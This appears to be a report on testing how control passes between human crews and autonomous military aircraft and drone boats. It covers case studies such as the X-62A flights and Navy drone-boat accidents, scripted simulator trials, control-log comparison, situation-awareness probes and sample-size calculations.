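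Cropsey gave no measurements, so his warning is informed opinion rather than a trial result. The warning is credible partly because it is inconvenient for his own office, which oversees buying and testing such aircraft. It also fits the desk experiments on fan-out, in which operators had no aircraft of their own to fly.

But his remedy could cause trouble during a transfer. Software that hides detail from the current pilot also hides it from the next one, who may need to know why a drone is low on fuel or ignoring a waypoint. The display could stay simple in ordinary flight and show more during a transfer, but the receiving pilot would then have more to read at a busy moment.

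Transfers would themselves add work. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones seamlessly. If a pilot received four drones during a sortie and later passed all four on, the eight handovers would take more than three minutes of talking at the 25 seconds each that London air traffic controllers took. Data messages could replace much of that talking, but the pilot would also have to read them.

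### AI-flown fighters with a safety pilot

In another kind of trial, the pilot sits in the aircraft that the software flies. The best-known example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for software control. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA flew it 21 times with AI software, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software with a switch, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. In May 2024, the aircraft carried the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Such flights are now routine at close range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next step.

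A disengage switch gives less protection than it seems to. In some of the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing at 1,200 miles an hour. They would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot who waited for the software to make a visible mistake would act too late. The pilot has to disengage earlier, when the aircraft breaks an agreed limit, or rely on software that enforces the limit.

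Saab and the AI company Helsing have flown AI software in simulated combat beyond visual range. In three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the pilot of a Gripen E fighter handed the flying to Helsing's Centaur software, which manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. This divided authority clearly, with the software controlling the flight path and the pilot deciding whether to shoot. However, a pilot who lets software choose the position and the moment may have little independent basis for refusing the cue. Public descriptions of the flights include little detail about the physical control that engages or disengages Centaur.

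The Air Force has been adapting F-16s for autonomy tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida since 2024, under a programme called VENOM. It says a pilot stays in the cockpit and can start and stop particular algorithms during flight. Stopping one algorithm lets testers isolate a problem without ending the test, but it can also leave the automation partly disengaged, a condition that contributed to the loss of Aeroflot 593. A pilot who stops the algorithm that chooses manoeuvres needs to know whether another is still controlling the throttle.

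Sikorsky avoided such mid-air ambiguity in 2022 demonstrations of an optionally piloted Black Hawk by transferring control on the ground. The pilots moved a cockpit switch from piloted to autonomous and got out, and the helicopter then flew with nobody aboard. Because a crew on the ground has time to check the transfer, the demonstrations are weak evidence about switching in flight, when a pilot might be moving the controls as the software takes over.

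### Drone boats and outside autonomy software

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents that summer in the US Navy's tests of drone boats. In July, one boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat from another manufacturer hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the sea but survived.

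A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that software failures and human error had caused both accidents, and that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. One company may build a boat and its controls while another supplies the software that decides where it goes. If the connection between the two systems fails, the controls may keep the boat at the last speed they received, stop it, or wait for a human. Each company can test its own product thoroughly without discovering that the two products handle a lost connection differently.

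The towing accident also shows that someone must sometimes be able to remove control authority from everyone. No remote operator, autonomy software or stored plan should be able to command the engine of a boat under tow. An on-screen message that the software is idle is poor protection, since the software may become active again. A physical switch on the boat that isolates the engine would protect the crew even if every program had an incorrect record of who was in charge.

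This account comes from one unnamed source, and without logs it is impossible to say whether the main fault was in the software link or the operators' actions. Still, the two accidents, which the public learned of from journalists, are more informative about shared control than many successful demonstrations.

### The YFQ-42A crash

In April 2026, a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' counterpart to the YFQ-44A, crashed in what TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* calls a "takeoff accident". The company's president, David Alexander, traced the crash to a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. By his account, then, the crash was not caused by a failed transfer of control, although control of such drones does pass between ground stations and fighters.

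The crash would count as a transfer failure if, for example, the autopilot had disengaged without anyone taking over, or a new station had sent it unsuitable settings. A miscalculation by an autopilot that is properly in control is a different problem, because its operators may know exactly who has control and a better handoff would not help them. Nothing in Alexander's explanation suggests a transfer failure, but the explanation comes from the manufacturer, and an investigator would want to check it against the record of commands and mode changes before take-off.

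The fault still matters to anyone who takes over such a drone. A pilot in an ordinary aircraft can disconnect a bad autopilot and fly by hand. Anduril told Janes that it did not design the YFQ-44A for remote piloting, so a fighter pilot who took control of the drone's tasks and noticed it flying badly could only send new orders to the same software.

### How many successful flights are enough

If the October flight included one successful transfer to the F-22 pilot and one back, those two successes would not rule out a high failure rate. A procedure that failed 78 per cent of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty. After *n* independent transfers without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

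| Transfers without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these figures assume that the public would hear about failures. If a programme announces only its successful flights, a hundred announcements put no upper limit on the failure rate. Stassis reports that the Air Force intends to use the data from the October flight in software integration and further tests, so its engineers may know far more than the announcement reveals.

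Rehearsal also makes demonstrations look better. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Anduril tested control of the drone with simulated and real hardware before the October flight. This is good engineering practice, but it means the pilot and the ground team probably knew when the transfer would come. A crew in combat might have to accept control of a drone without warning because its previous controller had been shot down.

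Safety pilots can also hide failures. Suppose one transfer in ten goes wrong and the safety pilot catches 95 per cent of those errors before they do harm. An outsider counting only accidents and aborted flights would see one failure in 200 transfers. Reporting every intervention and its reason, including unnecessary interventions, would correct this.

Live trials are better at revealing unexpected interactions than at measuring how often they occur. The drone-boat accidents exposed a problem between two companies' software that a simulation would include only if its programmers had anticipated it. Larger exercises should reveal more, because more people and vehicles will be exchanging control. The first large exercise for the US Air Force's YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 drones is Emerald Flag, in December 2026. Two of each had reached Florida by 3 December, according to flight-tracking data cited by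 Trevithick and Altman (2026) in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*.

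## Scripting transfers of control into human-in-the-loop trials

A large exercise such as Emerald Flag will involve many transfers of control, but researchers can't choose when each one happens or repeat it with a second crew. They can do both in a scripted trial with real operators, where they plan particular transfers and decide beforehand what a good response would be.

### The fields of a scripted transfer

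Eight fields define a scripted transfer. The example uses the invented crew that received only the camera, with an actor as the forward pilot.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Function transferred | Camera, but not flight path |
| Giver | Forward crew |
| Receiver | Rear crew, the people under study |
| Trigger | Rear crew requests control |
| Signal shown | Camera responds, and a small label shows level 3 |
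| Mission phase | Transit towards the edge of cleared airspace |
| Correct response | Command a small turn, notice that nothing happens, and request level 4 |
| End condition | Rear crew has the flight path, or the drone is a mile from the edge |

Experimenters should decide on the correct response before the trial, or they may be tempted to accept whatever most crews did. If competent pilots would differ, the script should list every acceptable response. The end condition also has to cover failure, because a crew that never notices the problem may otherwise crash the simulator and miss the rest of the mission. The battery failure in the French robot experiment fits the same form.

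Varying the fields soon produces more scripts than anyone can fly. Six event types, four functions, four mission phases and three warning strengths make 288 combinations. Covering every pair of settings, such as each event type in each phase, takes at least 24 scripts, but those scripts could miss a failure that depends on three settings at once.

### Deriving events from past failures

Testers can take most event types from the accidents and studies described earlier. They can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, to look for failures that have not yet happened. They draw every controller, human or automatic, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they then consider whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.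 The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists these four possibilities. Finally, testers work out how each dangerous case could arise.

| Event type | Earlier case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planned handoff | Routine drone handovers | Nothing, if the crews do it well, so it serves as a baseline |
| Silent disengagement | Eastern 401, Aeroflot 593 | Nobody gives a command that the vehicle needs |
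| Contested takeover | Nagoya | Two controllers give opposing commands |
| Mismatched settings | Nogales, Nevada | The new station sends a command its crew did not intend |
| Lost link and return | The lost-link plan that a crew never updated | Software follows a plan that no longer fits |
| Crew relief during an engagement | The Canadian air traffic controller who left during a conflict | A command comes late, twice or out of order |

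STPA has exposed a confusing transfer on a real aircraft before its test flight. In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a jet drone, under the control of neural networks trained by trial and error in simulation. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, report that the remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but that a network was not always flying the aircraft when it was on. The abstract of their earlier paper, reprinted in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper*, describes the possible confusion as "potentially catastrophic".

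The drone also had an automatic manoeuvre that levelled the wings and nose and steadied the speed before returning control to the pilot, but the analysis found that this created new risks. According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues after the mandatory safety reviews and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

Bowers and Thomas also give a teaching example that would make a good script. A drone low on fuel aborts its landing because its software infers a strong crosswind from how the aircraft is flying at altitude. The operator has a report of acceptable wind on the ground, expects the drone to land, and so does not command a landing. Testers could reproduce this by giving the operator the ground report and no warning that the software is about to abort.

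STPA does not estimate probabilities, and the quality of an analysis depends on who takes part. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis and want operators and the test team involved.

### Choosing the moment

Experimenters can start a transfer at a set time, at a set point in the mission, or when measurements show that the crew is busy.

Crews work at different speeds, so a transfer triggered at a fixed time, though the easiest to run, will reach them at different stages of the mission. Suppose the busiest part of a mission lasts 90 seconds and is equally likely to begin at any moment between minutes 17 and 27, depending on when the crew finds its target. A transfer at minute 22 would catch only the 15 per cent of crews whose busiest period began in the previous 90 seconds, and no other fixed time would do better. In a trial with 12 crews, about two would face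 the transfer at their busiest, and the average result would mostly reflect quieter moments.

A mission-state trigger ties the event to the crew's progress, for example by starting it 20 seconds after the sensor operator zooms in on a vehicle. Software can detect a zoom or a stick movement, but an observer may have to recognise the first line of a spoken checklist, so observers need to agree beforehand on what counts as the trigger. Some crews will never reach the required state, and for them the script should drop the event, because running it in another phase would test something different.

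A workload trigger starts the transfer when signs such as heart rate or missed secondary tasks suggest that the crew's workload is peaking. But crews who stay calm may never set it off, so the trial would mostly test crews who were already struggling. If the software averages workload over the past minute, the transfer could also start as late as 60 seconds into a 90-second peak.

In *Transition to Manual*, a driving simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) compared returning control to drivers at regular intervals with returning it after they had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers' attention to the road and their steering were steadier when transfers came at regular intervals, but drivers in both conditions took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. The study can't separate the effects of distraction from those of surprise, because the regular transfers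 were also more predictable.

For most military trials, the best compromise is to trigger transfers by mission state and record crew workload throughout. The transfer then happens regardless of the crew's stress, and analysts can check whether it coincided with peak workload.

### First exposures and the order of events

A crew that has missed one silent disengagement will probably watch for the next. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on events such as a stall and wind shear, presented both as they appear in training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied much more.

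Each crew can therefore be truly surprised only once. With 20 crews and five unannounced event types, each type can come first for four crews. Later exposures are still useful because they resemble the performance of a squadron that has just been warned about a fault. Analysts should report first and later exposures separately, since an average of the two would not describe either situation.

Practice and fatigue also affect later events, so experimenters vary the order of events between crews (counterbalancing). With six events, six orders are enough for each event to appear once in every position and directly follow every other event once. The first crew gets the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. For each new crew, the experimenter adds one to every number in the previous crew's order, with 6 becoming 1.

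Counterbalancing the order of events works best with six short missions containing one event each. In a single long mission, the story limits the possible orders, because a crew cannot attack a target it has not found. Counterbalancing also assumes that each event affects the next to a similar degree, but a silent disengagement probably makes a crew more suspicious than a routine handoff.

Including routine handoffs and missions without failures can keep crews from growing suspicious as quickly. It also shows whether alerted crews have started to disconnect automation that is working properly.

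### Briefings, actors and debriefings

Crews need to know how the system works without knowing which event is coming. Dehais and colleagues told their participants about four possible failures, only one of which occurred, whereas Beringer and Harris did not tell their pilots to expect any. Listing possible failures is less deceptive, but it makes participants think about them. Either way, experimenters should tell participants at the start that they are withholding some details until the end, and that anyone may stop at any time.

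Actors can play the losing crew, a supervisor or an air traffic controller. Each needs a list of facts to volunteer and a list of facts to give only if asked. If the actor playing the losing pilot leaves out the stored minimum altitude, a gaining pilot who asks about it should get a true answer, because asking is part of a good handover. Actors should rehearse with a crew that isn't in the trial, since a pause or a change of tone can reveal that something is about to happen. Everyone needs a phrase that stops the trial and that no actor uses for any other purpose.

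In the debriefing, the experimenter should first ask an open question about what happened, then ask who or what the participant thought was in control, and only then explain and replay the event. After the robot experiment, Dehais and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed the low battery. A question that names the fault may lead someone to "remember" a warning they did not understand at the time. Crews from the same squadron will talk to each other, so experimenters should ask them to keep the events secret, and should vary which event comes first so that a leak is less useful.

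### A 40-minute surveillance and strike mission

The script below is an invented example for a simulator. The participants are a drone pilot and a sensor operator, and actors play everyone else. The drone should stay at 10,000 feet. Mission states trigger every scripted event, and the minutes are planning estimates.

| Event, phase and expected minute | Trigger | Function, giver and receiver | Signal | Correct response | End condition |
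|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned handoff, transit, 4 | Drone passes the first waypoint | Flight path, launch pilot to test pilot | Spoken offer and screen message | Compare settings, accept aloud, test with a small turn | Turn confirmed, or 3 minutes pass |
| Mismatched settings, arrival, 10 | Drone reaches the search area, and the supervisor asks the pilot to change consoles | Flight path, first console to spare console | An 11,000-foot minimum on a settings page | Correct the minimum before switching | Settings match, or drone climbs 300 feet |
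| Silent disengagement, search, 17 | 20 seconds after the sensor operator zooms in on a vehicle | Altitude hold, autopilot to nobody | A label disappears, with no tone | Restore altitude hold or fly by hand, and tell the other operator | Drone is back at 10,000 feet, or sinks to 9,500 |
| Lost link and return, tracking, 23 | Drone passes behind a ridge | Flight path, pilot to onboard software, then back after 90 seconds | Link warning, then a message that the link is back | State where the stored plan leads, then check mode and route before sending commands | Checks complete, or 2 minutes pass after the link returns |
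| Contested takeover, attack run, 30 | Pilot turns towards the target | Flight path, pilot to software that protects an airspace boundary | Boundary message, and the drone turns away | Stop opposing the turn, check the boundary, plan a new run | Pilot stops opposing, or 30 seconds pass |
| Crew relief, engagement, 35 | Sensor operator starts the weapon release checklist | Camera, test operator to relief operator | Supervisor orders the relief by radio | Postpone the relief, or stop the checklist, brief and restart it | One named operator has the camera, and the checklist is complete or restarted |

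The mismatched settings are the first surprise in this version, so the crew may already be suspicious when altitude hold disengages. Other crews would need a version in which altitude hold disengages earlier. For the relief to be a crew's first surprise, the transfers before it would have to go smoothly.

The contested takeover needs a second version in which the software's boundary is out of date and the pilot is right to override it. If the software were right every time, crews could do well by always deferring to it.

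### Limits in live flight

The XQ-58A's safety arrangements conflict with the need for surprise. The aircraft limited the neural network's commands and disabled the network if it exceeded set speeds or altitudes, and the remote pilot could disable it at any time. The team was also briefed on unsafe things the network might do. In a live trial, researchers can keep some surprise by telling the safety pilot and test conductor about the scripted event, but not the operator under study.

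Testers could not easily change the limits at which the aircraft disabled the network. Bowers and Thomas explain that testing this function therefore required flying to the real limits. They recommend adjustable limits, which would let testers set an artificial floor thousands of feet above the ground and script a disengagement there.

Some equipment for triggering events already exists. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *2023 FTSW Tutorial Part Two* (2023), a speaker describes a fault insertion box as a long-standing part of flight testing. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System* describes software that monitors commands between a drone's AI and its autopilot. Similar software could start a scripted transfer and end it if the drone strayed too far.

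If a monitor that can also take control intervenes during a contested takeover, the crew may face two unexpected changes at once, so testers should include the monitor in their hazard analysis. Kerianne Hobbs and six co-authors (2022) did so for a crewed aircraft leading an uncrewed wingman, with a monitor that guarded against collisions and boundary violations.

Force fights near the ground, engine shutdowns and doubt about who controls a live weapon belong in a simulator. In flight, crews can practise planned handoffs, brief link losses at a safe altitude and strikes with simulated weapons.

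### Test guidance

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed rules for operational testing, which evaluates how a system would perform in service. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still included the manual without changes in July 2026.

The manual requires test agencies to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. Test plans must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teams and the use of simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. Scripted transfers would suit these requirements, but the manual has no separate procedure for testing a handoff. It also excludes reinforcement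 learning, the method used to train the XQ-58A's neural networks.

The 2025 guidebook addresses transfers more directly, although it is only advisory. In it, the Department of Defense recommends "clear, testable requirements" for authority, responsibility and handoff protocols. For systems with a human supervisor, the department suggests testing whether the system alerts the supervisor to an anomaly and whether the supervisor responds effectively. It acknowledges that its measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

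STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness code for fixed-wing military drones, has specific design requirements for handovers. The station in control must be clearly identifiable to all operators, and positive control must continue throughout the handover. Testers could turn both requirements into pass-or-fail conditions for a scripted handover, but would have to write the scenario themselves. Britain's closest equivalents, the directive on dependable AI in JSP 936 and the human factors standard Def Stan 00-251, are much broader.

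Outsiders may struggle to find out how US programmes apply their guidance. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon's operational test office, which issued the manual, has removed all public reports from its website. Two members of Congress objected that publishing annual reports helps ensure critical deficiencies are fixed before they harm service members.

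### How artificial a scripted failure is

A planned failure differs from a real one because the stakes in a trial are lower and failures are more frequent. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that expecting trouble helps pilots, so a crew's success in a trial is weaker evidence of how crews will perform in service than a crew's failure. If trained crews keep missing a disengagement while they are looking for faults, they will probably miss it in service too.

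Trials can represent the equipment's part in a failure much more realistically. The lever position at Nogales and the minimum altitude in Nevada were ordinary settings that a simulator can reproduce exactly. Scripted trials can test whether a new display or checklist helps crews notice such settings more reliably, but not how often the settings occur in service.

Trials can also produce unplanned failures, as the MD-88 and Ressac cases did. If an unplanned transfer occurs, staff should pause the script so that the next planned event does not obscure it, and record it in the same eight fields as scripted transfers.

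## Measuring the quality of a transfer

Two crews can respond correctly to a scripted transfer, one within a second and the other after half a minute in which nobody was flying the aircraft. To tell them apart, testers need to know who had control of each function at every moment and who thought they had it.

### What a control log can miss

Measurement naturally starts with the system's own log, which should list the station or program in control of each function and the time of every request, release and grant. But the log records only what the software detects. In the Ressac case that Pizziol and colleagues describe, the software recorded that the autopilot was flying when a person was in control, because it could not detect the safety pilot's switch.

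A log can also be right about who has permission but wrong about who is moving the controls, as the displays were on Aeroflot 593. Testers can catch both kinds of error by fitting a sensor to every physical switch and comparing each command with the movement of the control surface. They may have to add this equipment themselves, since the Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that test instrumentation often provides incomplete information about a system's status and control.

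Timing errors are easier to fix. If two ground stations' clocks are four seconds apart, a perfect handoff can appear to have a four-second gap. Every recording, including video and radio, should use the same clock.

### Comparing logged and believed control

Once testers have corrected the log, they can compare it with what each person believed. Suppose control of a drone's flight path passes at 100 seconds. The giver believes they released it at 97 seconds, and the receiver believes they gained it at 108. For 11 seconds, neither of them thinks they are in control. The giver is wrong for the first three seconds and the receiver for the other eight.

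In the reverse case, the receiver believes they gained control at 98 seconds and the giver believes they kept it until 106, so for eight seconds both think they are flying the drone. If the drone accepts commands from only one station, the other person's commands do nothing, and that person may mistake this for a fault. If it accepts commands from both, the two people can work against each other, as the pilots did on Air France flight 011.

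Let *L* be the time control actually passed, *G* the time the giver believes they released it, and *R* the time the receiver believes they gained it. If *R* − *G* is positive, it is the length of the gap. If it is negative, its size is the length of the overlap. A separate figure, the time during which the person in control did not know it, is

unaware time = max(0, *L* − *G*) + max(0, *R* − *L*)

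| Case | *L* | *G* | *R* | Nobody believes they have control | Both believe they have control | Unaware time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 100 s | 97 s | 108 s | 11 s | 0 s | 11 s |
| Overlap | 100 s | 106 s | 98 s | 0 s | 8 s | 0 s |
| Both late | 100 s | 104 s | 104 s | 0 s | 0 s | 4 s |

The last row shows why testers need the log as well as the two beliefs. The giver and receiver agree throughout, but for four seconds the giver is sending commands that have no effect and the receiver doesn't know they should be flying. Something similar happened aboard the USS John S. McCain, where neither sailor knew that the lee helm controlled the steering. In the invented case that opened the first section, both crews agreed that the rear station was flying the drone, so comparing only their beliefs would have shown a perfect handoff.

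The formula assumes that control passes in an instant. In a "break before you make" transfer, nobody can command the aircraft between release and acquisition, so testers should log the two times separately. They should also make the comparison separately for each function, since a crew can be right about who controls the camera but wrong about who controls the flight path.

### Dating a belief

Testers cannot record exactly when a belief changes, but they can narrow down the time from what people do and say. Suppose the giver sends a last command at 95 seconds and takes off the headset at 98. The receiver asks "Is it mine yet?" at 104 seconds and sends a first command at 109. The giver's belief probably changed between 95 and 98 seconds, and the receiver's between 104 and 109. The gap between the two changes therefore probably lasted 6 to 14 seconds, and testers should report that range instead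 of a single figure.

Each kind of evidence can mislead. A receiver who already knows they have control may have no reason to send a command for several minutes. A pilot may say "I have control" out of habit before checking. Asking people afterwards is useful, but they may adjust their memories once they know how the event ended.

Gaze has a similar weakness, because an eye tracker can show that someone looked at the label naming the station in control, but not that they understood it. Mercier and colleagues report that in the French robot experiment, most of those who failed to understand the conflict had looked at one or more of its signals. Dehais and colleagues combined gaze with actions, heart rate and questions afterwards, which is more convincing than any one measure alone.

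### Other measures of a transfer

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first correct action | Time from the trigger to the response specified in the script | A lucky guess counts as understanding |
| Disturbance | Largest departure from the intended path, and time taken to return | A vehicle can fly steadily with a dangerous stored setting |
| Completeness of the briefing | Share of the necessary facts that the receiver got | One missing fact may matter more than all the others |
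| Mission loss | Seconds without the target in view, or tasks missed | A quiet scenario hides a bad transfer |
| Workload | Crew's ratings straight after the event | A crew that doesn't know it has control may feel relaxed |
| Gaze | When each person looked at the control display | Looking is not understanding |

The time to the first correct action differs from the takeover time in driving studies, which usually ends at the first deliberate action of any kind. Analysts also have to account for crews who never respond. If six of ten crews respond after five seconds and four never do, the average among those who responded is five seconds, so the design looks better than one with which all ten crews respond after seven seconds. Analysts should always report the share of crews that responded before the end condition along with the time.

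To measure disturbance, testers need a comparison run without a transfer, because wind and ordinary steering also move a vehicle off its path. They need to keep measuring well after the transfer, since a mismatched setting may take effect only later, as in Nevada. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies describe a method that measures how the human and machine parts of a system behave before, during and after a disturbance. They call it promising but want more research to validate it.

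To score the briefing, testers can adapt a proposal from Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. Commanders already tell units which facts they most need about the enemy and the surroundings. These facts are called essential elements of information. Green and colleagues suggest scoring how many of them a unit reports, how accurately and how quickly. A list for a handover might contain 20 facts. If the giver states 16, one incorrectly, and the receiver can later repeat 12 correctly, the scores are 80 per cent mentioned, 75 per cent correct and 60 per cent retained. This method needs no interruption, but Green and colleagues stress that nobody has yet validated it.

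Counting errors is of limited use in measuring the quality of a transfer. Dehais and colleagues point out that procedures do not always define a correct action, that operators sometimes improve on them, and that experts make errors but fix most of them. They prefer to look for conflict, in which an agent cannot reach a goal that matters. The duration of a conflict is probably a better measure of a transfer than the number of wrong button presses, since a crew that corrects a wrong press in a second has done little harm.

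### Probing awareness with SAGAT and SPAM

Testers can also ask crews directly what they know. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask about what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. A signal alerts the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have time. The score depends on how long the operator takes to answer correctly.

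*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM, meaning the percentage of studies in which each method detected a difference that the researchers expected. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 per cent across 152 studies, and 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM's was 64 per cent. However, Endsley invented SAGAT, and a study can fail to find an expected difference because none exists.

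The broader review *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) covers 14 systematic reviews and 38 measurement tools. It found little evidence on the quality of most tools. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and the review tentatively recommends it as current best practice. This is progress since Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement*, which found no valid and reliable tool for military command systems and linked the need for one to friendly fire, including the Tornado shootdown.

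Questionnaires in which operators rate their own awareness are much easier to use than probes, but the results seldom match. The questionnaires may measure confidence or workload instead. This is a serious flaw when assessing a transfer, because a receiver who wrongly believes that the other crew is flying may be entirely confident. Green and colleagues report that operational tests nevertheless rely mostly on surveys to measure awareness.

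Testers also can't infer awareness from a good result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A crew may succeed by luck, or know exactly what is wrong but lack the time to fix it.

### How a probe can alert the crew

"Who is controlling the flight path?" is the most useful question to ask a crew in a study of transfers, but it also gives the crew the biggest hint. A crew that had not thought about who was in control will now check, and will notice an autopilot disengagement it had missed.

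Endsley found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that examined SAGAT found such an effect. Other reviewers consider SAGAT's freezes intrusive, especially outside a simulator. This evidence only partly shows whether a method gives away a hidden fault, because a method could do so without changing average performance.

Testers can make a question about who has control less revealing by mixing it with others about fuel, weather and airspace, and by asking the same set in missions where control never changes. Sometimes an actor can ask it as part of the scenario, for example by playing an air traffic controller who wants to know which station is flying the aircraft. For a crew's first surprise, it is safest to ask only after the end condition, or to treat the freeze as the end of the event. Testers could also ask the question to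 a random half of the crews and check whether those crews respond faster than the rest.

A single freeze at a random moment in a 40-minute mission has less than a 1 per cent chance of landing in an 11-second gap. Testers therefore need to add freezes timed to the transfer, and vary the delay between crews, for instance 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Each freeze shows what one crew believed at one moment, and together they show how quickly crews learn who has control. Testers should also keep the freezes at random moments so that crews do not come to associate a freeze with a transfer.

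SPAM is less suited to measuring the gap, because a busy operator may postpone the question until the transfer is over and then read the answer from the screen. But because operators can consult the screen, SPAM is a good test of the display. It measures how quickly a crew can find out who has control once someone asks.

Freezing a live operational test is impractical, so Green and colleagues suggest separate exercises that last less than a day, involve some of the participants, and include deliberate pauses for questions.

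### Sample sizes for rare misses

A miss is a crew's failure to notice a transfer before the end condition. If the true miss rate is *p* and the crews are independent, the chance that *n* crews all notice is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10 per cent, testers need enough crews that a clean result would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time if the rate were 10 per cent:

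0.9^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

The trial therefore needs 29 crews. For a rate below 5 per cent, it needs 59, because ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4. Quality Digest gives the same formula and figure of 59 for manufacturers who sample their products.

These numbers allow no misses. To allow one, testers need 46 crews for the 10 per cent limit and 93 for the 5 per cent limit, and they have to decide before testing whether to allow it. If they plan for 29 crews but add 17 more to reach 46 whenever they see one miss, a design with a 10 per cent miss rate has about a 7 per cent chance of passing instead of 5.

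A programme that can test only 59 crews may reject a display that meets its requirement. If the display's true miss rate is 2 per cent, the chance that all 59 crews notice is only 30 per cent.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Ten crews that each face the event three times provide less evidence than 30 crews that each face it once, because a crew that noticed once will probably notice again. If each crew either always notices or never does, the second and third exposures add no information, and a test in which no crew misses the event only rules out miss rates above 26 per cent. In the earlier example of 20 crews and five types of event, only four crews meet each type as their first surprise, so even if all four notice it, the miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent.

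Few military trials can recruit 59 fresh crews, so testers should also use measures that give more than a yes or no. With far fewer crews, they can use gap length to show that one display is better than another, because every transfer contributes a time. Gap length can't prove that misses are rare, however, and an average can hide a single crew that took two minutes, so testers should also report the longest gaps.

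### One score or several

Publications from 2025 identify a lack of team measures but do less to supply them. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has focused on the technical product and neglected how operators work with it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for measuring human-machine teaming and calibrated trust during development, to avoid costly rework. In its autonomy guidebook, the department writes that current metrics rely on single-use test cases and that reaction time and accuracy may not be enough. It recommends standard measures of role clarity and awareness but sets no pass mark for either.

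*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) divides existing measures into those centred on the human, the machine and the team, and argues for combining them for a balanced evaluation. Combining them could mean reporting all three kinds or merging them into a single number.

A single number is practical because a buyer has to choose one ground station, and a published formula is easier to challenge than a committee's overall impression. But the ranking can depend on the formula's weights. In this invented example, higher scores are better.

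| | Awareness of who has control | Briefing | Low workload | Equal weights | Half the weight on awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 50 | 90 | 90 | 77 | 70 |
| Station B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 72.5 |

Station A ranks first when all the measures have equal weight, but not when awareness makes up half the score. Its crews' workload may even have been low because they did not know they were flying and so were relaxed.

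Tessier and Dehais make a related criticism of ALFUS, a US framework that rates the autonomy of uncrewed systems. ALFUS merges separate scores for mission difficulty, environmental difficulty and independence from humans into a final score, which they say lacks a clear meaning. They themselves merge measures of gaze and heart rate into an index of attentional tunnelling, but that index is meant to detect one condition, and they could compare it with what observers saw. No similar observation could show whether a transfer's "true" quality was 70 or 77.

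A composite score is defensible when its parts measure the same thing and testers can check the total against something else. Even then, it can hide useful detail. SAGAT showed higher sensitivity in studies that, among other things, analysed awareness by level or by question instead of merging all the answers into one score.

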